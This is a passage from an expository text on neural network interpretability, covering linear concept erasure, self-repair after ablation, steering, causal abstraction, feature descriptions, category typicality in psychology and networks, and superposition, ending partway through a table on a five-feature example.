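*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that deletes far less. It is based on a theorem that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean representation. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's score, as the usual training losses are.

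In the proof, a linear classifier gives an input x the score b + w·x, so its average score for a class is b + w·μ, where μ is the mean representation of that class. If all classes have the same mean, they all get the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing every score with that average never increases the average loss, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess. If the means differ, the slope of the standard cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is not zero at the best constant guess, so some small change in the weights improves the prediction.

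To erase a concept, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal. The method, also called LEACE, does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. W rescales the space so that every direction varies equally, P keeps only the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts that part from x. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction.

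In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas the older iterative method removed 360 and still left some of the information. The iterative method did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE did the most at layer 11, so where a model appears to use a concept can depend on the method used to delete it.

They then erased part of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model relies on something in those directions, though erasing part of speech also removes properties that vary with it. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, higher than the 2.90 of a predictor that ignores context.

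### What linear erasure leaves behind

Information about a concept can remain even when inputs with and without the concept have the same mean. Suppose that, along some direction, half the inputs with the concept lie at −1 and half at +1, and all inputs without it lie at 0. Both means are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But two ReLU neurons can compute the distance from 0, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which separates the classes perfectly. Later layers contain many such neurons.

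*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. Suppose that nine in ten inputs with the concept lie at −1 and the tenth lies at 9, while inputs without it lie at 0. Both means are 0, but an input with the concept lies below one without it 90% of the time. If the classes are equally common, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of inputs correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

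If a behaviour survives linear erasure of a concept, the network may still be using that concept in another form. The LEACE paper conjectures that it is generally infeasible to block every non-linear way of reading a concept without destroying other information.

### When another component takes over

A behaviour can also survive an ablation because a different part of the network takes over. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, copy the remaining name to the output. Knocking out these heads caused backup heads, which don't normally copy the name, to copy it instead.

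*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such compensation matters in a model with 7 billion parameters. It compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. In most layers, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation might also disrupt later layers.

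Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt, for instance, made layer 20 contribute more than before. Late layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that contributes 10 points would appear to contribute only about 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in several families of models. The compensation was imperfect and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the loss.

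In the simplest case, a behaviour occurs if component A or component B is working. Each is sufficient, but ablating either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary. Only ablating both shows that the behaviour requires at least one of them. Researchers who don't know which components can substitute for each other would have to search through combinations, and GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs. Measuring each component's direct effect on the output avoids this search but misses any effect the component has through later layers.

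### Steering too hard

Steering tends to make a feature look more important than it is. Claude claimed to be a bridge when its Golden Gate Bridge feature was set to ten times its highest observed activation. In ordinary use the feature never gets near that strength, and people can discuss the bridge with Claude without getting this reply. The experiment shows that the feature is connected to the model's output about the bridge, which supports describing it as a Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it doesn't show that the feature causes a particular behaviour at normal strength.

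A direction may also steer an output well without tracking the corresponding property of the input. For example, Marks and Tegmark's text-likelihood direction steered a model's true-or-false outputs well but didn't track whether the input statements were true.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions avoid extreme values, but researchers first need to find where the network stores the variable they want to swap. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns a map, usually only a rotation, that converts the activations into new coordinates. Researchers swap one or more coordinates between two runs, convert the result back and let the network continue. Training adjusts the map until the outputs match the predictions of a proposed algorithm.

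Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. Roughly, the map can recover the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output, and select activations that make the network produce that output. The map therefore does the computing, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

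This also happens in practice, in experiments that used the same kind of sentence about two people as the GPT-2 study and an algorithm that checks the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm closely with trained models too small to do the task. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained larger model.

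The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test names had not appeared in training. Testing on inputs that differ enough from the training data can therefore expose some of these false alignments.

Another response is to restrict the maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on which class of maps is allowed, and that this class should be chosen according to what makes for good explanation and prediction. A rotation was enough to find the expected algorithm in one network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards: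 assigning separate parts of the system to separate variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Simple maps aren't safe either, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. It has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). Now take a new coordinate at 45° to both:

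c = (gender + number)/√2

Both subjects are singular, so c is −√2 for "the man" and 0 for "the woman". Copying c from the run on "the woman" into the run on "the man" adds 1 to both gender and number, which moves the verb halfway to the plural. A linear map that also stretches the space can move it all the way. The swap then makes it look as if gender determines whether the verb is plural, although the gender neuron has no effect.

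The same pattern appeared in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping one of these coordinates changed the answers to sums much as a stored carry would. But ablating both coordinates only reduced accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same method could use the carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would not do.

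The ablation result alone would be ambiguous, because a backup could also have kept accuracy high. The ability to add arbitrary amounts is harder to explain with a backup. It suggests that the map had combined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes sums with a carry and one that changes the answer.

In a similar earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap is misleading if it relies on a direction that the rest of the network does not use. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions. For Sutter, Yao and colleagues, the important question is whether the network itself connects the two directions, which swap accuracy cannot determine.

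### What makes a feature fire and what it brings about

Even when a feature has an effect, a description of its inputs may not describe that effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found little evidence that GPT-2's neurons causally influence the concepts in GPT-4's explanations of them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) studied the difference between inputs and effects for SAE features and neurons from four language models.

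One of their features fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. This suggests that the feature promotes the word "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars. The label "business competition" could therefore have high precision and recall for this feature without indicating its effect on the model's output.

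Two methods were used to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. One calculates directly from the feature's direction which tokens it should promote. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns each list of tokens into a description. To test the descriptions, the model was steered with the feature and with two random ones, and another model was asked which of the three sets of texts fitted the description. Descriptions based on outputs generally did better on this test, while descriptions based on activating inputs were better at predicting what activates the feature. The gaps were often large, up to 15–30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

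They also compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that fit together, as in the "war" example | 23% |
| Output description is broader | 23% |
| No clear connection | 13% |

So a single short description would leave something out for most of these features. For example, one feature fires on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months.

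The output descriptions can capture only what a list of tokens suggests, so they may miss a feature that tracks position in a text. The steering test also relies on amplifying features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the strengths so that each feature changed the model's predictions by a comparable amount. This makes the comparison between features fairer, but the features may never reach those strengths without steering.

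## Does a graded response mean that a concept has no definition?

A feature's activation varies, often widely, even among inputs that fit its description equally well. On the classical theory, an input either meets a concept's necessary and sufficient conditions or it doesn't, so one might expect every input that meets them to get the same response. A graded response might then seem to be a sign that the concept has no such conditions. Psychologists made this argument about human concepts in the 1970s, and Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, call it the most influential argument against the classical theory in psychology.

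### Apples, olives and bookends

People readily judge how good an example of a category something is. In one set of ratings, on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), apples scored 1.3 as a fruit, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. People are also faster to confirm that an apple is a fruit than to confirm that a pomegranate is, and they make fewer mistakes about typical members.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied why people rate some members of a category as more typical than others. They chose 20 members from each of six categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, and had 400 students list the members' attributes. Four of the categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. The one for fruit was "you eat it", which also applies to other foods, such as bread.

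They then gave each member a family resemblance score. An attribute is worth one point for every member that has it, and a member's score is the total for all its attributes. If 15 of the 20 fruits are sweet and 3 have a stone, a sweet fruit with a stone gets 18 points for those two attributes. Ranking the members by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

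Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical fruits had 16 attributes in common, and the five least typical had none. They think this is why people insist that the members of a category share many attributes, even when people can't name one without a counterexample. The category's name brings the best examples to mind, and those do share many. Anyone who describes a network's feature from its top activating examples can make the same mistake.

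In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) studied borderline cases. Thirty students decided, in two separate sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their answers between sessions. According to *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, the students changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate items, compared with under 3% of the clear ones. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

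Hampton later reanalysed their data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. The more typical an item was, the more likely students were to accept it, and the relation looked like a threshold curve with some systematic deviations. A similarity cut-off that varies slightly between people and from day to day would produce such a curve. The deviations came partly from unfamiliar items, which people rate as less typical than their category membership would suggest.

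### Some even numbers are better than others

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, ran the same tests on concepts that do have definitions, such as "odd number", "even number" and "plane geometry figure". Their subjects gave graded ratings for these too. They rated 8 as a better even number than 34, for example, and were faster to confirm that 8 is even.

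Armstrong and colleagues asked new subjects whether membership in each category is a matter of degree, to check whether the earlier subjects had thought that evenness comes in degrees. Laurence and Margolis report that all of the new subjects said "even number" is all or nothing, but then still tended to rate 8 as a better example than 34. Many also said that "fruit" is all or nothing.

People rate some even numbers as better examples than others, although "even number" has a definition, so graded ratings can't show that "fruit" lacks one. The better evidence against a definition of "fruit" is that fruits lack common attributes and people's answers about borderline cases are unstable. Someone unsure whether 34 is even can check by dividing it by 2, but nobody has a similar test for whether bookends are furniture.

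Some psychologists responded with dual theories, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for recognising members quickly. For example, grey hair and a fondness for baking are signs of a grandmother, but a woman is a grandmother because she has a grandchild. On this view, typicality ratings measure how many of the usual signs something has. Laurence and Margolis object that dual theories still have to supply the core, and for most concepts nobody has found a definition that could serve as one. They also point out that many concepts have no prototype, including "not a wolf" and "objects that weigh more than a gram", the second of which has a clear definition.

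A concept can have a sharp boundary even if its examples get graded scores. Laurence and Margolis list six attributes of birds: flying, singing, laying eggs, being small, nesting in trees and eating insects. If an animal gets +1 for each attribute that people credit it with and −1 for each of the others, a robin scores 6, a vulture −2 and a chicken −4. With a cut-off at −5, all three would count as birds, but the robin would still rank first. A neuron with a threshold on its weighted sum works in the same way.

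This score still fails as a definition, because no cut-off can include chickens and exclude bats. A bat flies, is small and eats insects, so it scores 0, which is higher than the chicken. A graded score can define an all-or-nothing category if and only if every member scores higher than every non-member, however much the scores vary within each group. For a feature to meet this condition, its activations must separate inputs that fit the category from the rest with an AUROC of 1.

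### Do networks share human typicality?

If networks represent categories as people do, their scores should be higher for typical members. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) tested this on three image classifiers in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*. They collected 16 new pictures for each of eight categories, such as bananas and teapots, and 30 people rated how well each picture fitted their idea of the category. The rank correlation between the ratings and the networks' scores for the right category averaged 0.63 to 0.67. An older kind of classifier, based on simple image features, reached only 0.28. The average ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.92, which is roughly the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach.

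The training labels for these networks were all or nothing. A label recorded whether a picture showed a banana, but not how good an example of a banana it was. The networks still produced graded scores, so a graded response is weak evidence about whether the category a network learned from had a sharp boundary.

Lake and colleagues also measured typicality as closeness to a prototype, defined as the average activation vector of the category's training images. In the top layer, this measure predicted people's ratings equally well, and the fit improved steadily with depth. But people preferred a spotless yellow banana, while one network scored a greenish plantain about as high. For teapots, the three networks' correlations with people were only 0.07 to 0.38.

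In a simplified network, typicality itself has an exact definition. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses networks that learn which properties go with which items. Such a network develops an internal axis for each major distinction in its data, and an item's typicality is its coordinate on that axis. Suppose the data consist of a robin, which has wings and flies, and a penguin, which has wings but doesn't fly. If a table records these properties as ones and zeros, its singular value decomposition places the robin at 0.85 on the strongest axis and the penguin at 0.53. The table alone determines how much more typical the robin is.

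Language models follow human typicality less closely. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) found that typicality accounted for 10–25% of the variance in the probabilities that models assign to words, or a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, in categories that were well represented in the training data. However, *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) compared eight language models and ten vision models on 27 concepts and found that the language models agreed more closely with human judgments than the vision models did. The earlier figures for images may therefore depend on the choice of categories and on rating pictures instead of words.

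Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested category boundaries and typicality separately. They extracted the vectors that over 40 open models use for 1,049 words from classic psychology experiments, including those of McCloskey and Glucksberg. To test boundaries, they clustered the words by assigning each one to the group with the nearest mean, then compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. To test typicality, they measured the similarity between each word's vector and the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". These similarities had a correlation with human typicality ratings of 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text.

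Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. But their clustering method always produces sharp boundaries, so its agreement with human categories shows only that members of a category lie near each other, not that the model represents a boundary around them. The typicality test assumes that the vector for a category's name is close to the category's prototype. The vector for "bird" has to serve every use of the word, so it may lie far from the average of the vectors for individual birds. Lake and colleagues used an average of members and got much higher correlations, although with images.

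### What the strength of an activation carries

Activation strength can mean different things in different features. For the Arabic-script feature, it works like confidence, since strong activations are much more likely than weak ones to be responses to Arabic script. In a curve detector, it measures how closely a curve matches the orientation that the detector responds to most strongly, and a poor match may still clearly be a curve.

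The strength of a neuron's activation might also separate concepts within that neuron. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded the activations of neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on news stories about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. For each neuron, the activations on stories about one topic roughly followed a bell curve. In the neurons that responded most strongly to a topic, the curves for different topics had different means and limited overlap, while the curves overlapped most in the least responsive neurons.

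They therefore assign a concept to a range of a neuron's activations, and not to the whole neuron. If the activations for a concept have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the range is

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where τ sets the width. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on sports stories, 4 on business and 6 on technology, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. With τ = 2.5, the ranges are 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. No single threshold picks out business stories, because any threshold low enough to include them also admits the technology stories. "Activation between 3 and 5" picks them out almost perfectly.

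To test the idea, Haider and colleagues tried to remove one concept from a model without harming others. Suppressing neurons only when their activations fell within the concept's range did less damage to other concepts than silencing the neurons completely. The difference was up to 25 percentage points, and up to 14 in Llama.

Their examples suggest that the ranges are less separate than this makes them sound, because the subject seems to change gradually from one to the next. The business stories that activate one neuron about as much as the average business story are ordinary reports on shares and earnings. Stories near the top of the business range are about technology companies, such as one on Oracle's database sales, and stories near the bottom have an international setting, such as one on the London Stock Exchange's plans for an Asian headquarters.

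Fereidouni and colleagues measured how much the activations for different concepts overlap in every neuron of a layer of Gemma 2 2B. Their score is 0 if a neuron's activations are distributed identically for every concept and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The averages on five datasets were 0.31 to 0.41. If the activations for two concepts follow bell curves, a score of 0.40 corresponds to means one standard deviation apart, and the best threshold classifies 69% of inputs correctly. SAEs did better, reaching 0.71 on news topics, which corresponds to a gap of about two standard deviations and 85% correct. So activation ranges may be useful for selected neurons, but for most neurons they overlap too much to serve as definitions.

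### Where to put the threshold

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* that the most reliable signals are concentrated in the very highest activations. They derived a direction for each of many concepts, such as "car" or "joy", and measured how far each token (in an image, a small patch) lies along it. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the directions for "animal" and "person" were both active on the dog, although the photograph contained no person.

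Most tokens that belong to a concept are hard to tell from other tokens. On a dataset of labelled surfaces, Goldberg and colleagues set a response threshold that only 2% of tokens outside the concept exceeded. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the concept's own tokens exceeded it, but most images containing the concept had at least one token that did.

They used this to detect whether a concept occurs anywhere in an image or text, by checking whether any token exceeds a high threshold. On everyday photographs, this gave an F1 of 0.83 in Llama 3.2 11B Vision, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative, asking the model directly. For emotions in text, the F1 was 0.45, compared with 0.35. Detection usually worked best with a threshold that only 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceed, except with SAE features, where the exact share made little difference. Goldberg and colleagues suggest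 this is because SAE training already encourages sparsity.

They explain the high activations by the way attention heads copy information between tokens. An idealised head reads and writes along a concept's direction. It increases each token's activation sᵢ by a weighted average of all the activations, where the weight on token j is proportional to exp(γsᵢsⱼ). Tokens with high activations therefore give more weight to other tokens with high activations. If 98 tokens have an activation of 0, one has 1 and one has 2, then with γ = 1 and the average added at full strength, the new values are 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the top two tokens grows by 57%, while the gap between the second-highest token and the 98 lowest grows by only 13%. After many repetitions, attention concentrates on the tokens with extreme activations, and the relative differences among the highest activations shrink.

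Raising a threshold normally improves precision but lowers recall, and the best balance depends on what one is classifying. Suppose each image has 200 patches, half the images contain a car, and a car covers 40 patches. Suppose also that 40% of car patches and 2% of other patches exceed a low threshold, while 10% of car patches and 0.01% of other patches exceed a high one. If patches exceed each threshold independently of one another, the results are as follows.

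| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "This patch is part of a car": precision | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| "This patch is part of a car": recall | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| "This patch is part of a car": F1 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| "This image contains a car": precision | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| "This image contains a car": recall | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| "This image contains a car": F1 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Nearly every image without a car has some patch that exceeds the low threshold by chance. Most patches of a car fall below the high threshold, but nearly every car has at least one that exceeds it. The high threshold is therefore much better for classifying images and much worse for classifying patches. The contrast would be weaker in practice because real patches aren't independent. But the calculation suggests that the advantage of very high thresholds comes partly from the detection rule, which classifies a whole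 image by whether any single token exceeds the threshold. The weaker activations may still carry information about the concept, or they may be interference from other features whose directions overlap with this one.

### A prototype and a boundary at once

A category can be organised around a prototype and still have a sharp boundary. Suppose a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean, where the means of two classes are a and b. An input x is nearer to a exactly when

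2(a − b)·x > ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The left side is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and the right side is a constant, so this is a neuron with a threshold. If a is at 4 on a line and b is at 0, the boundary is at 2. Inputs at 2.1 and 4 both belong to the first class, although only the input at 4 is at its centre. Being nearer to a than to b is necessary and sufficient for membership, so in this case the class is defined by its prototype.

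Image classifiers can come close to this arrangement if they are trained for long enough. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described neural collapse across three network designs and seven datasets. They kept training after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In the last layer before the output, the images of each class clustered more and more tightly around their mean, and the class means spread out until they were equally far apart. The output weights lined up with the means, and the networks came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

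If the collapse were complete, all the training images of bananas would lie at the same point, and none would be more typical than another. New images would still lie at different distances from the mean, so Lake and colleagues could use that distance to predict typicality. The collapse also concerns the final layer of classifiers with a fixed set of labels, so it is weak evidence about features in the middle of a language model.

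The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has argued that natural concepts are convex regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, if two shades both count as red, then every shade between them should too. Nearest-prototype categories are always convex, because the boundary between any two prototypes is flat and each category lies entirely on its own prototype's side of every such boundary.

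In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Lenka Tětková and colleagues measured how far this holds in networks. For one measure, they draw a straight line between the representations of two examples of the same class and find what share of the points on the line the network assigns to that class. For the other, they link each example to its nearest neighbours, follow the shortest path between two members of a class, and count how many examples along the way belong to that class. The second measure allows for concepts that lie along curved surfaces, where a straight line would pass through regions with no data.

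Researchers found approximate convexity in networks for images, text, audio, human movement and medical data. Training a network further on a specific task generally increased it, and classes that were more convex before this training tended to be classified better afterwards. A classifier's last layer guarantees perfect straight-line convexity, because choosing the class with the highest weighted sum produces flat boundaries. The results for earlier layers are therefore better evidence for Gärdenfors's view. But the convexity found was only approximate, and a region with a few dents needs a longer definition than its prototype provides.

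### Boundaries that move when a network is retrained

Suppose someone turns a picture of a banana into a picture of a cucumber in 1,000 small steps, and an image classifier's banana score falls steadily along the way. With fixed weights and a fixed threshold, the score drops below the threshold at one step, say step 612, which anyone can find by running the pictures through the network. People asked to pick the last picture that shows a banana would probably disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers, as they did about bookends.

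However, training starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. A network trained with another seed has different weights, and its banana score might cross the threshold at step 587. Each network has an exact boundary, but the boundary's position varies with the seed. Of 100 networks that differ only in their seeds, all might accept the picture at step 500, 40 at step 600, and none at step 700.

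According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Timothy Williamson defended in the 1990s, the word "banana" also has an exact boundary, but nobody can know where it is. Slightly different usage of the word would have moved the boundary, so anyone who named the right step would be right only by luck. The networks' boundaries also depend on small accidents of history, but we know exactly where they are. A supporter of this theory would still say that at step 600 either the 40 networks or the other 60 are wrong about bananas, and that we can't find out which.

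On a degree theory, "this is a banana" can be partly true, for example to degree 0.4. A supporter of this theory would treat step 612 as a product of the threshold and look for a graded quantity behind it. The obvious candidate, the activation, may be the wrong one, because a typical banana and an odd-looking one can get scores as different as 8 and 34 while both are fully bananas. The share of networks that accept the picture may be a better candidate, because it can be 1 for all the clear cases and fall only near the boundary. However, another 100 seeds might give a share of 0.43 instead of 0.40, and degree theorists would need to say which figure is the degree of truth.

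Neither theory rules out definitions. Laurence and Margolis point out that a definition can be exactly as vague as the concept it defines. Something is a black cat if and only if it is black and a cat, and a cat whose colour is between grey and black is a borderline case of both the concept and its definition. Similarly, a vague description may be the best account of what the 100 banana scores have in common, because an exact description of any one of them would have to include details that differ between seeds.

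## What does superposition do to a definition?

A feature may respond weakly to an input because the input is a borderline case of its concept, or because a different feature is active and the two features' directions overlap. This overlap can make a description of the concept inaccurate even when the concept itself is sharply defined. The size of the effect depends on how many features share the space and how often they occur together.

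### Distributed, polysemantic, superposed

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between distributed representation, polysemanticity and superposition, which people often use interchangeably. A feature has a distributed representation if its direction combines several neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. A layer exhibits superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions. Because superposition is a property of the whole layer, studying one neuron or one feature can't establish it conclusively.

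Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose neuron A is at 0 and neuron B is at 1 on an English statement. Arabic text raises both by 1, while a question raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1.

| Input | A | B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English statement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arabic statement | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| English question | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Arabic question | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed. No threshold on either neuron alone picks out Arabic, because A has the same value for an Arabic statement and an English question, and B has the same value for an Arabic question and an English statement. But "A + B is greater than 2" holds for all the Arabic inputs and no others. So a distributed concept can have an exact condition if the condition may refer to a combination of neurons. This layer has no superposition, because it has two features and two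 dimensions.

Superposition always makes some neurons polysemantic, because there are more features than neurons, but it need not make features distributed across neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with 100 neurons, each of which responds to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The model represents 200 features, each with a single neuron, and can use the type of text to distinguish between a neuron's two features.

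### Chimpanzees and coffee

The idea of a distributed representation is older than these distinctions. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted it with a local representation, which uses one computing element per entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. Their definition combines distribution with something close to polysemanticity.

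They considered overlap between patterns useful. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network will now predict that gorillas like onions too. Patterns at right angles would prevent this kind of generalisation. The effect is harmful only when the items are unrelated, in which case it is called interference.

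This scheme allows classical definitions. To learn that only chimpanzees like onions, the network needs one group of units with the same pattern for every ape and another group that distinguishes the apes from each other. The shared pattern in the first group is then a necessary and sufficient condition for "ape", although no single unit stands for apes.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that the variables in such networks correspond to features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. In an exchange with Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn at about that time, Smolensky used coffee as an example. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it is found in a cup, a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a pattern for granules, and with a coffee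 tree it leaves a pattern for beans. On this view, the coffee patterns have a family resemblance but no fixed core.

Some trained networks seem to represent some concepts more simply than this. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of the first two representations was close to the third. "Pink ball" minus "ball" plus "elephant" was also close to "pink elephant". If this held exactly, "pink" would have a fixed core, a vector that it adds in every context. But the matches are approximate, the evidence comes from a handful of pictures, and pinkness probably varies less with context than coffee does.

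Even coffee might have an exact condition. If a flat boundary separates all its patterns from all others, a weighted sum of the units with a threshold identifies coffee perfectly. As with the "10 of 20" rule, the members of a category can satisfy such a test without sharing any one property.

### A network with too little room

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a very small network. It takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, Wx, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the list:

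x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i. Before the ReLU, the reading for a feature is its own value times the squared length of its direction, plus every other feature's value times the overlap (dot product) between the two features' directions, plus a bias. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with more weight on important features.

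The features in this network are the entries of x, which the researchers made up, but real networks come with no such list. The researchers' preferred working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. This works well for curve detectors, which appear in many kinds of vision models above some minimum size. It helps much less with a property that researchers have seen only in superposition, because calling it a feature means predicting that a larger network, which may not exist yet, would dedicate a neuron to it.

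Without the ReLU, the loss takes roughly this form, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this linear version, overlap is never worthwhile, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes this by turning negative readings into zero. If only one feature is active, a feature that points away from it causes no error, and a negative bias can also remove the error from small positive overlaps.

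The simplest case has two features and one number to store them in. The network can store x₁ − x₂ and read feature 1 from positive values and feature 2 from negative ones. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, the reading is right. If both are present with a value of 1, the stored number is 0 and the network misses both. Suppose each is present independently with probability p. The network then misses 2p² features per input on average, compared with p if it stores one feature and ignores the other. With p at 0.01, that is 0.0002 compared with 0.01. Sharing the number therefore causes few misses when features are rare, but above p = 0.5 the network would miss fewer features by storing only one.

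Elhage and colleagues found the same dependence on rarity in a network that had two dimensions to store five features of unequal importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features also formed triangles and tetrahedra. The researchers suspect that such neat shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model.

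The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. The network tends to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together, so that they don't interfere, and opposite directions for features that never do. The combinations that would cause errors are therefore mostly rare or impossible. If there isn't enough room, two features a and b that always occur together can merge into one direction, (a + b)/√2. A description of that direction that mentions only a would then be wrong, and no method of reading the direction could separate a from b.

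### Five features in a plane

The pentagon shows how overlap breaks a definition. Its five features, numbered 1 to 5, are directions of length 1 spaced 72° apart. Neighbours overlap by cos 72°, or 0.309, and the other pairs by cos 144°, or −0.809. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to stop a single active feature from making its neighbours fire. The table gives each feature's reading before the bias, so a feature fires if its reading is above 0.309.

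| Present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

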